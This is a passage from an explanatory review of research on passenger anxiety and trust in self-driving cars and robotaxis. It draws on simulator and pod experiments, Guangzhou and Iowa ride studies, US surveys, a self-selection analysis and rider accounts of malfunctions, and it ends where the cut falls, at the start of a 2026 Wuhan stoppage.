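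People ask the car itself similar questions when they can. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) sorted the questions participants wanted to ask a self-driving car, and 23.9 percent concerned repairing trust after something had gone wrong. Participants asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the car had recorded the other driver's number plate, and how it would get out of the snow, and some offered to help it.

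A control centre can answer such questions but may not be able to do what a driver does. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), one commercial robotaxi company told American lawmakers that its remote staff advise the vehicle on request and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. The Seoul passengers who wanted a human in an emergency may have imagined someone who could drive the car remotely.

In *Differential Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions on Human Trust* (2022), Seet, Harvy and colleagues tested whether the ability to take over matters. Participants rode in a simulated car while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. When the car malfunctioned, for instance by failing to slow down, they could take control at SAE level 3 but not at level 5, which is full automation. Trust fell immediately after malfunctions at level 5 but not at level 3. During the level 5 malfunctions,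 the recordings also showed a stronger urge to re-engage and a disruption of activity linked to planning. Seet and colleagues conclude that being unable to avert the danger damages trust more than the malfunction itself does.

Robotaxi passengers, like the full-automation group, can't take over. But the failures in that experiment threatened a crash, and a frozen screen need not. In Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers in a level 3 simulator did trust the car less right after a failure, though their trust recovered fully over time. Being able to take over may soften the loss of trust, but it doesn't reliably prevent it.

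The Seoul ratings also fit this explanation only in part. If riders had mainly learned that no human could help, they should have rated every malfunction higher, but only the navigation system's rating clearly rose. The other three fell less than fear of the road did, so the missing driver may have kept those ratings up while other fears declined, but that doesn't explain the extra point for the navigation system. The riders also believed that a technician was on board, so they did not think they were alone.

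Without a driver, passengers may also blame the whole vehicle for a fault. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, points out that a taxi passenger can put bad driving down to one driver. In a driverless car, an unexplained manoeuvre may count against the vehicle as a whole, and passengers could treat a frozen screen the same way.

### The accident alarm

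Yoo and colleagues staged one abnormal event. On the quiet stretch past the apartment complex, the passenger's display showed a message that an accident had happened ahead, with one button to stop the car and another to call a service representative. The alarm was meant to reproduce the strange warning sound from the questionnaire, although it warned of an accident on the road rather than a fault in the car.

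Six riders clicked because of it, with a mean rating of 4.50. Among the causes with at least five clicks, only alleys had a higher mean. Some of the anxiety came from not knowing what the message meant. One passenger thought a problem inside the car had set off the alarm, and wondered why the car should stop for somebody else's accident. Another kept waiting because they didn't know how to respond, and said they would probably not have been anxious if they had known about the buttons. The car had given passengers more information than usual, but it still made them anxious because they didn't know what to do with it.

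The alarm also led to a real malfunction. Two thirds of the women reached the control centre, but the other third pressed the button and got no connection because of a communication error. Getting no answer in what seemed to be an emergency could easily have raised their later ratings of anything that stops responding. But they were too few to explain riders' higher score for the navigation system. The first test had 21 riders, at least three of them men, so a third of the women means six people at most. Even if all six had rated the frozen system 7, the other 21 of the 27 riders whose answers the published mean seems to include would have averaged 5.14, well above the non-riders' 4.45.

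None of the men tried to call. Two thirds pressed the button that stops the car, and one third pressed nothing. Yoo and colleagues conclude that women actively seek information in abnormal situations, whereas men wait for guidance and judge the situation for themselves. Their evidence is weak because they report percentages without the number of people. Only seven men took part in the study, so the thirds must describe either three or six of them. If the figures describe three men and three women, three callers chosen at random from the six would all be the same sex one time in ten (2 of the 20 possible combinations). With six men and twelve women, a split like this would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

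Even if the difference is real, stopping the car is arguably the more drastic choice and hardly counts as waiting for guidance. The women and men may also have differed in age or driving experience. Above all, the button presses record what passengers did, not how anxious they were, and there are no separate anxiety ratings of the alarm for men and women. So the result doesn't show that malfunctions worry one sex more than the other.

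### Losing trust and getting it back

The Seoul riders rated a failure they had not experienced. Other researchers have made a vehicle fail and measured the effect, but nearly always on trust rather than anxiety. Trust is usually lower when anxiety is higher. In *Scared to Trust?*, for example, people who were more anxious when introduced to automated driving trusted it less.

Researchers at Ulm University in Germany ran two motorway experiments in a driving simulator. The car was automated to level 3 and overtook other vehicles by itself while participants played a game on a tablet, but they remained responsible for supervising it. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for some participants. It gave a warning, signalled right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The automation worked again after a short stretch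 of manual driving.

The first experiment had 31 participants. The second had 47, and the researchers prepared about half of them for failures. They told this group that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also described the stop in detail and let them experience one in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

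| Group | People | Trust before | Trust just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, malfunction | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Experiment 1, no malfunction | 15 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Experiment 2, unprepared, malfunction | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Experiment 2, unprepared, no malfunction | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Experiment 2, prepared, malfunction | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
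| Experiment 2, prepared, no malfunction | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

In the first experiment, trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction and had recovered by the next rating. The malfunction probably didn't cause the whole fall, because trust also dropped by 0.11 in the group without one. Subtracting that drop leaves a loss of about half a point. The researchers suspect that people were more critical at that rating because its questionnaire was longer than the ones before and after it. By the end of the main drive, trust did not differ significantly between the two groups (5.99 with a malfunction and 5.72 without).

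In the second experiment, unprepared participants whose car failed lost 0.47 points of trust and recovered just as quickly. Prepared participants whose car failed lost only 0.08 points, less than the 0.12 lost by prepared participants whose car never failed. Hearing about failures beforehand did not significantly lower trust at the start (5.19 for the prepared participants and 5.33 for the others).

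The explanation probably protected the prepared group, rather than the practice alone. Everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction in a practice drive, but without being told why it happened, and their trust still fell when it happened again. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways. The evidence that preparation helped is also weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the dip in trust separately for each group and found it significant in only one, but they did not test whether the two dips differed from each other. With 11 and 12 people in the groups, the 0.39-point gap between the dips could be partly luck.

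These participants were supervising drivers with a steering wheel, so they may have recovered more easily than passengers would. The experiments still resemble a robotaxi failure quite closely in that the car responded to the fault by stopping, without prompting anyone to prevent a crash.

The best test with passengers comes from Jaguar Land Rover. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials in which 25 passengers each rode alone in a prototype level 4 pod at about 10 km/h, with an emergency stop button and a two-way radio. Each passenger took nine trips of about four minutes. On the fifth, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped about 15 centimetres short of it and lost all power five seconds later. The wall was a fabric sheet with more space behind it, but the passengers did not learn this until afterwards.

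Trust dropped sharply but recovered on the next trips. By the seventh trip it was higher than just before the incident. Another 25 passengers had the same incident on their first trip. Their trust fell by about as much but took around seven trips to return to its starting level. After nine trips, eight uneventful and one with the incident, the two groups trusted the vehicle equally, so the order of events affected how quickly trust recovered but not where it ended up.

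Proctor suggests that passengers who had already had several good rides could treat the failure as a momentary glitch. First-time passengers have no earlier good rides to weigh against it. The trials were small pilots, run at low speed on a closed site, and Proctor reports no significance tests, so the figure of seven trips is very approximate. Still, the difference between an early and a late failure is large and easy to believe.

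In the review *Trust in automated vehicles*, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue that experience should be measured by the range of situations a person has met, including malfunctions and recovery from them, rather than by kilometres travelled. The review is mainly about drivers, and it treats what it calls perceived behavioural control over automation as important. This is the expectation that the system will operate the vehicle and that the driver can regain control if necessary. A robotaxi passenger can expect the system to operate the vehicle but cannot expect to regain control.

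By this measure, the Seoul riders had narrow experience. In an hour they had learned how much they depended on the screen, but not what the car would do if the screen went blank. That kind of ride could well raise the predicted anxiety. If so, the rating should fall again after a rider has seen the screen fail and the car carry on safely or pull over, much as trust returned in the pod.

### People who only watched

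All of this assumes that the ride raised the rating. The higher rating may instead come from the comparison, because the online raters were picturing a newly licensed friend driving, and a frozen screen in that friend's car is just a nuisance. Both this explanation and the one Yoo and colleagues offer imply that a navigation failure matters more when no driver is visible. The two explanations differ on whether people have to ride in a driverless car to realise it.

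Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, provide some evidence that malfunctions don't worry riders more. At the University of Michigan, 70 people, mostly students and young adults, sat at a desk and watched recordings of two real driverless rides. In one, the car could not get through a construction zone, the remote support team gave it wrong guidance, and the car did not clearly explain why it had stopped. The other ride went smoothly. Participants then rated feelings such as nervousness, anxiety and fear from 1 to 7.

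Their anxiety averaged between 4.2 and 4.6 for the ride with failures, depending on the group, and about 3.0 for the smooth one. Heart rate was also higher during the failures, though skin conductance was not. So just watching a video of a driverless malfunction can worry people. It is unclear which part of the ride worried them, because the car got stuck, the human helpers made a mistake and the explanation was missing, all on the same ride.

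Before the videos, one group had read and watched material about self-driving accidents, another had received material about safety benefits, and a third had received nothing. The material changed how much they trusted such cars at that point, but had no significant effect on their emotions or trust after the rides. Preparation did help in the Ulm experiment, but it was of a different kind. Participants there had learned why the car stops and what it will do next, which a passenger cannot learn from accident statistics.

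The Michigan results are also a reason for caution about using trust as a measure of anxiety. Trust was nearly two points lower after the ride with failures, but in the analysis by Avetisyan and colleagues, changes in anxiety accounted for only about 18 percent of that difference, and lost confidence for 47 percent. Participants rated their emotions and their trust at the same time, so these shares don't establish what caused what. Still, a passenger's trust could return after a failure while some of the anxiety remained.

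The Michigan participants had just watched a failure, whereas the Seoul raters were predicting how they would react to one described in a single sentence. Even a sentence about a driverless car might not have shown non-riders how much a passenger depends on the screen. Direct observations of passengers are still scarce. Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues (2025), in *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, write that very little is known about how passengers react to unexpected events.

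## How anxiety and trust change over first and later rides

The Seoul study compared riders with non-riders. Other researchers have questioned the same passengers before and after a ride in a vehicle that really drove itself. Nearly all their questions were about trust. Only a team in Iowa also had passengers rate their anxiety during the ride.

### The first ride

For *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 30 people who had never been in a self-driving vehicle on a 15-kilometre trip through Guangzhou in late 2023. They used driverless taxis that the Chinese company Pony.ai was already running commercially there. Each participant sat in the back beside an experimenter for about 40 minutes, with another experimenter in the front passenger seat.

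Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate six statements about trust from 1 to 7 before and after the ride. The average rating rose by 0.74 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.34 to 1.13. For comparison, a malfunction in the Ulm simulator lowered trust by about half a point. Wang and colleagues had no control group, so some of the gain could come from answering the same questions twice or from politeness towards the experimenters.

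The wording of four of the six statements also changed between the two questionnaires. For example, "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle" became "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle", which changed the question from what people expected to how they judged one trip. Someone who expected to feel fairly safe and then had a quiet ride would give a higher score the second time, even if they still hesitated to book another. The clinical studies of fear found a similar gap between what patients expected to feel and what they felt.

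The other two statements kept their wording. One was that the participant would not take a driverless car in complex traffic, and the other that they would not take one in terrible weather, such as fog. These two come closest to describing specific scenarios, but Wang and colleagues publish only the average of all six statements. A gain of 0.74 in that average is about 4.4 points across the six. The four reworded statements could account for all of it, at about 1.1 points each, while people remained just as unwilling to ride in fog.

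Wang and colleagues acknowledge that every car ran smoothly and nobody rode alone. Their result applies to uneventful, accompanied rides outside the rush hour, taken by people aged 18 to 36. Although trust rose, willingness to use and pay for driverless taxis increased by 0.69 points among men and did not change significantly among women. There were only ten women, so a moderate rise among them could easily have gone undetected.

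### The second ride

In a later study from the same research group, *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He recruited 16 people with an average age of 23 who had never ridden in a self-driving vehicle. Each took two half-hour trips in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou, at least three days apart. The study mainly tested a display of the car's planned path, which had no significant effect on trust.

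The table shows how trust changed, using the same six statements. The changes are all relative to the first questionnaire.

| When participants answered | Change in trust since before the first ride |
|---|---|
| After the first ride | +0.55 |
| Before the second ride | +0.38 |
| After the second ride | +0.59 |

About two thirds of the trust gained on the first ride remained days later. The second ride added 0.21 points, which was not significant, and brought trust back to almost exactly its level after the first ride. Xie and colleagues conclude that the first ride matters more than later ones and advise operators to concentrate on first-time customers.

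That conclusion rests on a small sample. The first ride's gain has a margin of error of about 0.33. If the second ride's gain has a similar margin, its true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about half a point, nearly as much as the first ride added. The difference between the two rides was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Xie and colleagues note that their design could reliably detect only large effects. The first ride probably does more, but the data aren't enough to conclude that trust stops growing after it.

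Part of the drop between the rides may come from the wording of the questions, since participants went back from "I felt safe" to "I would feel safe". Some of what people learn on a ride also seems to fade. Participants rated how consistent the car was and whether they could predict what it would do, and these ratings were 1.46 points higher after a ride than before it, a much larger change than in trust. But they were not significantly higher on the second trip than on the first, so most of the gain seems to have disappeared within days and returned with the second ride.

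Trust also rose in a study where passengers' motion sickness scores increased significantly during the rides. Xie and colleagues chose people prone to motion sickness and had them watch documentaries about food and history, with a quiz afterwards that affected their pay. Watching the screen left participants less time to study the traffic, so they may have had fewer chances to become anxious than the Seoul riders.

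### Anxiety at particular places

Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, measured the anxiety of 85 people aged 65 and over who rode a converted Ford Transit on a 90-minute loop through eastern Iowa. The route included highways, small towns, a gravel road and an Amish community where the shuttle shared the road with horse-drawn buggies. A safety driver sat at the wheel with a co-pilot beside them, and a researcher rode in the back.

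Passengers rated their anxiety from 0 to 10 before setting off and at nine fixed places along the route. They started from one of four stops at random, so some reached the gravel road early in the ride and others late. This let the researchers separate the effect of a place from the effect of having been on board for an hour. Anxiety was low throughout and did not change significantly as the ride went on (p = 0.98) or differ significantly between places (p = 0.98).

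Some passengers' reactions differed from the average. In the project by Mason and colleagues, the share of the route that the shuttle drove itself rose from 58 percent in the first phase to 93 percent in the third. In the third phase, a few passengers became more anxious when the shuttle merged onto a highway or reached a highway intersection. In Seoul, joining sections had the highest mean anxiety of any cause, although only one rider had clicked there. Merging could plausibly frighten a minority of riders because the vehicle must find a gap at speed among drivers who may not make room, but two small observations don't establish this.

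After the ride, passengers trusted automated vehicles more, were less suspicious of them and thought them more reliable. Their intention to use one also rose, but not significantly once Mason and colleagues corrected for the number of statistical tests. Passengers in the third phase felt safer in general than those in the first and worried less about pedestrians and cyclists, but their anxiety ratings at moments such as merges were, if anything, higher.

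Anxiety was so low from the start that it could not fall much. How Mason and colleagues recruited passengers helps to explain the low ratings. They emailed 701 people on the mailing list of the university's driving simulator and also used flyers and word of mouth, and 235 people answered the survey. They excluded anyone with an anxiety disorder who had recently had acute anxiety or a panic attack, and anyone who would not feel comfortable riding with strangers. They acknowledge that their sample probably favoured people interested in the technology over people reluctant to try it.

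### Seeing the operator step in

Ordinary commuters are less common in this research, but a bus trial in Oxfordshire, England, carried mostly people who needed to get to work. *Passenger experiences of an Autonomous Bus service* (Clayton, Parkhurst and colleagues, 2024) reports a University of the West of England survey of 119 passengers on a free automated minibus in the summer of 2023. Eighty-four percent were travelling to or from the railway station, and only 13 percent had come just to try the bus. A human operator sat at the controls and took over when necessary.

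Clayton and colleagues questioned each passenger once, so they could only compare first-time riders (66 percent) with people who had ridden before. On nearly every question, the two groups did not differ significantly. First-time riders were somewhat more likely to say that the bus handled junctions worse than a human-driven bus (p = 0.061). The researchers also ran the same comparisons for sex and age, so one result this weak could easily be due to chance.

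Most passengers (88 percent) agreed that they felt safe because a human operator was on board, so their answers don't show how they would feel without one. One interviewee said that if he had never ridden the bus and it arrived without a driver, he "wouldn't be too bothered". Having seen the driver take over 60 percent of the time, by his estimate, he would now be slightly more nervous. His first answer resembles those of the online raters in Seoul, who had no ride to base their ratings on. Another passenger wanted to see the bus drive itself on more trips before he would be confident without an operator.

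A ride can therefore make a passenger more anxious about the next step in automation if it reveals how often the car needs help. The Guangzhou passengers saw no such need. If most trips on a commercial service go smoothly, customers' trust should rise, but it could drop again when a car gets stuck and has to wait for help.

### Surveys of riders and non-riders

Three surveys cover far more people than these experiments, and in each one riders are much more at ease than non-riders. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024), from the American market research company JD Power, covers 773 people in five cities with robotaxis and a national sample of 3,000. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. The largest survey, described in Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car*, covers 8,567 adults.

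| Survey | What it counts | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Power, August 2024 | Confident riding in a fully self-driving vehicle | 76% | 34% in robotaxi cities, 20% nationally |
| Bishop, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February and March 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |

The percentages differ partly because the questions were different. Batur and Pendyala count people who are only "somewhat" comfortable, and Bishop does not. Even so, 60 percent of Bishop's riders did not call themselves very comfortable with riding in a driverless vehicle, although they had already done it.

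Few other surveys contain enough riders for a comparison. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) shows that 61 percent of Americans would feel unsafe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 59 percent named technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis. But only 4 percent of the 1,112 respondents, about 45 people, had ridden in one. *Rise of the Machines*, a report from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center on a 2026 survey, found that 5 percent of residents in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had used a driverless taxi in the past year. The report does not separate their answers from everyone else's.

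The gap in JD Power's figures between non-riders in robotaxi cities and the country as a whole suggests that seeing the cars may help too. The non-riders surveyed in those cities had to have watched a robotaxi operate nearby. Women's answers in another survey also suggest this. InsideEVs reported that 56 percent of women in Waymo's service areas were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69 percent elsewhere. In San Francisco, 42 percent of registered voters called self-driving cars a good thing and 18 percent reacted negatively, according to a poll covered by Mass Transit.

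However, seeing the cars does not always make people trust them. Only 9 percent of Los Angeles County residents in the USC Schaeffer Center survey rated autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, though not significantly below the 12 percent for Uber and Lyft. The cities where companies launch robotaxis are also not typical. San Franciscans may have liked new technology more than other Americans did before the first Waymo arrived.

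Attitudes in the United States have barely changed. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) gives a confidence index of 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024, although the share of people who could correctly identify what full automation means rose from 43 to 58 percent. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73 percent uneasy.

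A national index could stay flat even if riding makes people more comfortable, because so few people have ridden. Riders make up 7 percent of adults, so if the ride itself caused the whole 51-point gap in Batur and Pendyala's survey, it would have raised the national share of comfortable people by about 3.6 points (0.07 × 51). A shift that small would be hard to see in an index of this kind.

### How much of the gap could be self-selection

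People who already feel comfortable with driverless cars are more likely to book them, and this self-selection could in principle explain the whole gap.

Self-selection could explain the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's figures only if people who were already comfortable were nearly eight times as likely to ride as people who were not. Scaled to 1,000 adults, the figures give 70 riders, of whom about 50 feel comfortable riding alone, and 930 non-riders, of whom about 195 do. If riding changed nobody's mind, 245 people were comfortable to begin with, and 50 of them (20 percent) rode. Of the 755 who were not comfortable, 20 (2.6 percent) rode.

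If the difference in riding rates was smaller, the ride must have changed some minds. The table shows this calculation for the same 1,000 people, assuming the ride made nobody less comfortable.

| How much likelier comfortable people were to ride | Riders comfortable beforehand (of 70) | Riders made comfortable by the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 15 | 35 |
| Twice as likely | 25 | 25 |
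| Four times as likely | 38 | 12 |
| Nearly eight times as likely | 50 | 0 |

The survey result is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell which row is true. A ratio of eight is plausible, because Batur and Pendyala report differences of similar size between demographic groups. People with a graduate degree were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college or an associate degree (18.1 against 3.1 percent). Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65 (12.8 against 1.1 percent). If age and education produce ratios this large, a person's comfort with the idea could plausibly produce one of four or more.

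People with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable as people who had not gone beyond high school. Higher earners were more comfortable and had also ridden more often, partly because the services run in prosperous cities and charge accordingly. Batur and Pendyala write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience" for comfort. Experience is the strongest predictor of comfort in their survey, but it may not be the cause. JD Power's *Most Consumers Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community* (2023) describes riders as adopters of new technology, as one would expect in the early years of any service.

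The Guangzhou before-and-after studies avoid this problem. Their gains of 0.74 and 0.55 on a seven-point scale suggest that riding builds trust, so the bottom row of the table is probably wrong. But the participants had volunteered to ride, and the gain might be smaller or larger among people who would never volunteer.

### Who is anxious to begin with

People also differ in how easily they become anxious in general, which psychologists call trait anxiety. Someone high in trait anxiety would probably rate most of the Seoul scenarios higher and be slower to book a first ride. *Scared to Trust?* links anxiety to low trust, so anxious people are likely to be missing from any sample of early customers.

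Wang and colleagues gave their 30 participants a personality questionnaire before the ride. People who scored higher on openness, the readiness to try new things, trusted the car more both before and after the ride, but openness did not significantly change how much trust the ride added. If open people are also the first to try robotaxis, comparing riders with non-riders will overstate how much riding increases trust. Neuroticism, the trait closest to trait anxiety, did not improve the statistical model enough for the researchers to keep it. This is weak evidence that general anxiety doesn't matter, because the sample was small and the most anxious people presumably had not signed up.

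In the Batur and Pendyala survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders wanted this as much as non-riders did. Riders should want it less if riding removed the fear of giving up control, or if people with that fear had stayed away. The answers fit neither possibility, unless almost everybody wants a way to intervene regardless of how anxious they are, much as people want a fire exit in a building they consider safe.

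The YouGov answers suggest that losing control of the car only partly explains why people distrust driverless cars. When Americans compared a driverless car with one they drove themselves, 72 percent thought their own driving was safer and 8 percent thought the driverless car was. When they compared it with a car driven by an average person, 65 percent still thought the human driver was safer and 7 percent thought the driverless car was.

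Women are warier of the technology than men. In the YouGov survey, 41 percent of women and 24 percent of men were very worried about driverless cars. Batur and Pendyala report that men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one. But a human driver can also cause anxiety. In Los Angeles County, 21 percent of women rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for services with a driver, while men's ratings hardly differed (25 and 23 percent). A woman who is nervous about the car's driving may therefore still feel calmer in it than in an Uber at night, and a question about general comfort would mix worry about the driving with worry about the driver.

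Age also matters, but the ride studies provide little evidence about it. Nearly half of Americans over 65 were very worried in the YouGov survey, compared with about a quarter of those under 45. The Guangzhou participants were all 36 or younger. Trust also rose among the Iowa passengers, who were all 65 or older, so the effect is not limited to the young, though 84 percent of the Iowa group had at least an undergraduate degree and all but one had an active driving licence.

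### Many rides

Yoo and colleagues expected some anxiety to fade with more rides, but nobody has tested this with robotaxi passengers beyond the second ride. Only one of the 119 passengers surveyed on the Oxfordshire bus had travelled on it more than five times. The closest evidence comes from the nine trips in the Jaguar Land Rover pod and the ten drives with adaptive cruise control, where trust levelled off after the fifth drive. But the pod never travelled in ordinary traffic, and the drivers using adaptive cruise control had a steering wheel.

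Some customers have now ridden hundreds of times, but surveying them would introduce another form of self-selection. Suppose 100 people take a first ride, and 80 rate their anxiety 2 out of 7 while the other 20 rate it 5. The average is 2.6. If the anxious 20 never book again, the average among returning customers is 2.0, although nobody has become calmer. Only a study that follows everyone from the first ride, including those who give up, would show whether riders become calmer or anxious riders leave. Xie and colleagues followed the same 16 people through both rides, which is a strength of their study despite its small size.

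No published study follows ratings of individual scenarios over several rides either. The Queensland ratings of particular manoeuvres and the Iowa ratings of anxiety at particular places each covered a single ride. The Iowa method would be easy to extend, since the route and the places stay the same. If the same passengers rode the loop five times, researchers could see whether the few who were frightened at the highway merge grew calmer there, or only on the quieter roads.

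## What riders of commercial robotaxis worry about

The passengers in Seoul had a hidden human driver. Evidence on real robotaxis comes mainly from two studies in China and from news reports, which mostly cover rides that went wrong.

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months, and asked them for screenshots or trip records as proof. Each interview took place in October or November 2025 and lasted nearly an hour. The interviewees were 19 to 29 years old, and 16 had used Apollo Go. Twelve had taken five rides or fewer, and the other six had taken from eight to more than a hundred. Deng and He also took 22 rides themselves, in three cities, and kept diaries of what they noticed and felt.

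Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), asked 30 first-time riders in Guangzhou to think aloud during a driverless trip and rate their trust every two minutes. The number of riders, their ages and the route closely match those in the group's before-and-after trust study, so both papers probably describe the same rides. The recordings therefore don't independently confirm that trust rises, but they include passengers' reasons, which the questionnaires lacked.

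### Helpless, or safer than with a driver

Deng and He's interviewees took their first ride because of low prices, friends' recommendations and curiosity. Most of what they liked afterwards came from not having a driver. They could change the temperature, pick the music or open a window without asking anyone, which mattered to two who called themselves introverted. They didn't have to put up with drivers who smoked, swore or used their phones. They could also see the route on the screen, and nobody asked them for extra money at the end.

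Riders disagreed about safety. One woman, who had ridden twice, feared being unable to intervene if something went wrong and doubted that human-written code could match a person's reflexes in an emergency. A man wondered whether the programmers even had driving licences. Others felt safer in a robotaxi than with a human driver. One woman had ridden with drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights late at night, and she found the robotaxi's slowness reassuring. Another remembered late-night arguments with tired or irritable drivers.

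The uneasy riders were thinking of a rare emergency, while the reassured riders were thinking of how some taxi drivers behave on an ordinary night. One person could easily hold both views, which a single safety score would not show.

Some regular riders keep watching the road. A woman who had taken 20 to 30 rides thought she paid more attention to traffic in a robotaxi than with a human driver, because she left that responsibility to the driver. By contrast, The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with a man who dozed off on his way home and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door.

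### Traffic danger

In Guangzhou, 11 of the 30 passengers described a total of 14 times when the car braked suddenly, swerved or changed lanes abruptly, for example because of a large truck. The rides took place outside the rush hour and lasted 40 minutes each, so passengers mentioned about one such manoeuvre for every hour and a half of driving. The manoeuvres often startled people, but two passengers had expected them and trusted the car as much as before.

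The table shows the reasons passengers gave when their trust rating rose, fell or stayed the same from one prompt to the next.

| Trust rating | Passengers who gave reasons | Number of explanations | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 21 | 31 | safe following distance, smooth driving, giving way to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Fell | 12 | 26 | puzzling lane changes, cutting across a bus's path, not slowing downhill |
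| Unchanged | 15 | 24 | cautious and predictable driving, simple traffic |

Over the whole ride, trust fluctuated in 16 passengers, rose in 11, stayed constant in two and fell in one. The complaints came from a minority: 12 passengers explained why their trust had dropped during the ride, giving an average of more than two reasons each.

These rides are a poor test of whether passengers get used to a close vehicle ahead, as the Seoul ratings might suggest, because the car kept a distance that passengers considered safe. They gave this as a reason to trust it more. Large vehicles alongside did bother people. One passenger, on a stretch full of them, found it "a bit scary, like sandwich biscuits". Another was uncomfortable when a sprinkler truck impaired the view. The passenger said this didn't affect the vehicle, but it still felt "just like there are no lights at night". This is only one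 remark, but it describes a blocked view during an actual robotaxi ride.

Cut-ins, which drew the most clicks in Seoul, also came up in Deng and He's interviews. Those riders mostly blamed the robotaxi's timid driving, saying that other drivers cut in because they know it will yield, and that it then brakes hard. A rider in Wuhan said this happened all the time. One man, who expected the robotaxi to drive politely, was shocked when it cut in on somebody else.

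Most complaints about the driving concerned inflexibility rather than danger. One woman remembered a car that stopped for more than half an hour because it kept letting others go. A man disliked riding an extra kilometre to reach a legal place for a U-turn. Riders also had to walk to fixed pick-up points, and they couldn't ask the car to stop for a bottle of water. But inflexibility can also put a passenger in danger, as when one car let a man out beside 200 metres of guardrail and he had to walk along the road beside traffic. He had picked the spot in the app, which didn't show the guardrail.

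Reports from the United States in September 2026 describe harsher experiences. Hively lists sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes among some riders' experiences. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, and that some needed months off work. Test drivers spend whole shifts in the cars, so a customer on a 20-minute trip runs a much smaller risk, but the hazard of sudden braking is real.

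### Malfunctions seen from the back seat

The woman who feared being unable to intervene also saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard during her second trip. She didn't know what they meant and at first wondered what was going on. Her reaction was fairly mild, but she said the message could have scared a more nervous person. This is the closest incident in either study to the frozen navigation system on the Seoul questionnaire.

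During the researchers' own rides, Deng panicked when the car drove abnormally slowly. Deng wanted to stop it and get out but could see no emergency button. Eventually Deng found a phone icon on the screen and explained the problem to customer service, and a remote safety driver took over and stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong. The Seoul passengers who were anxious at low speed were probably reacting to the street, but Deng was alarmed by the slowness itself, presumably because it looked like a fault.

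Deng couldn't find the controls despite studying robotaxis. The researchers also found safety instructions that contradicted each other. According to the safety video, passengers should press a button to open the door in an emergency, but according to the sign on the door, they should pull the handle twice. In Pony.ai cars, the SOS button was above the front passenger seat, where a passenger in the back could easily miss it.

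Interviewees also complained that the car rarely explained what it was doing. A woman who had taken 67 rides said the system sometimes announced that traffic was "a bit complex", always in the same words. Most wanted explanations mainly when something unusual happened, such as hard braking or a long stop. One said that being alone in a closed space could be a bit scary, and that knowing how long a stop would last would help.

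The Guangzhou recordings support the idea that passengers use the display to check the driving. When the traffic became complicated, one passenger became wary and started looking at the screen again. But over half of the 36 comments about the screen were negative. Passengers noticed, for example, that it showed bicycles and tricycles the same way and updated late.

A display can also be wrong. In 2026, the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson ordered two Cybercabs, Tesla robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, in Texas for a newspaper column. By his account, summarised in Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the first car stood still while its onboard assistant reported that it was moving. The second ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there and kept driving when it reached his destination. A columnist has reasons to exaggerate a bad ride,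 but the Seoul questionnaire missed the kind of failure he described in the first car, where the assistant contradicted what he could see through the window.

### Stranded or carried the wrong way

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan at about the same time. Police blamed a system malfunction and reported no injuries, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Passengers' experiences differed greatly.

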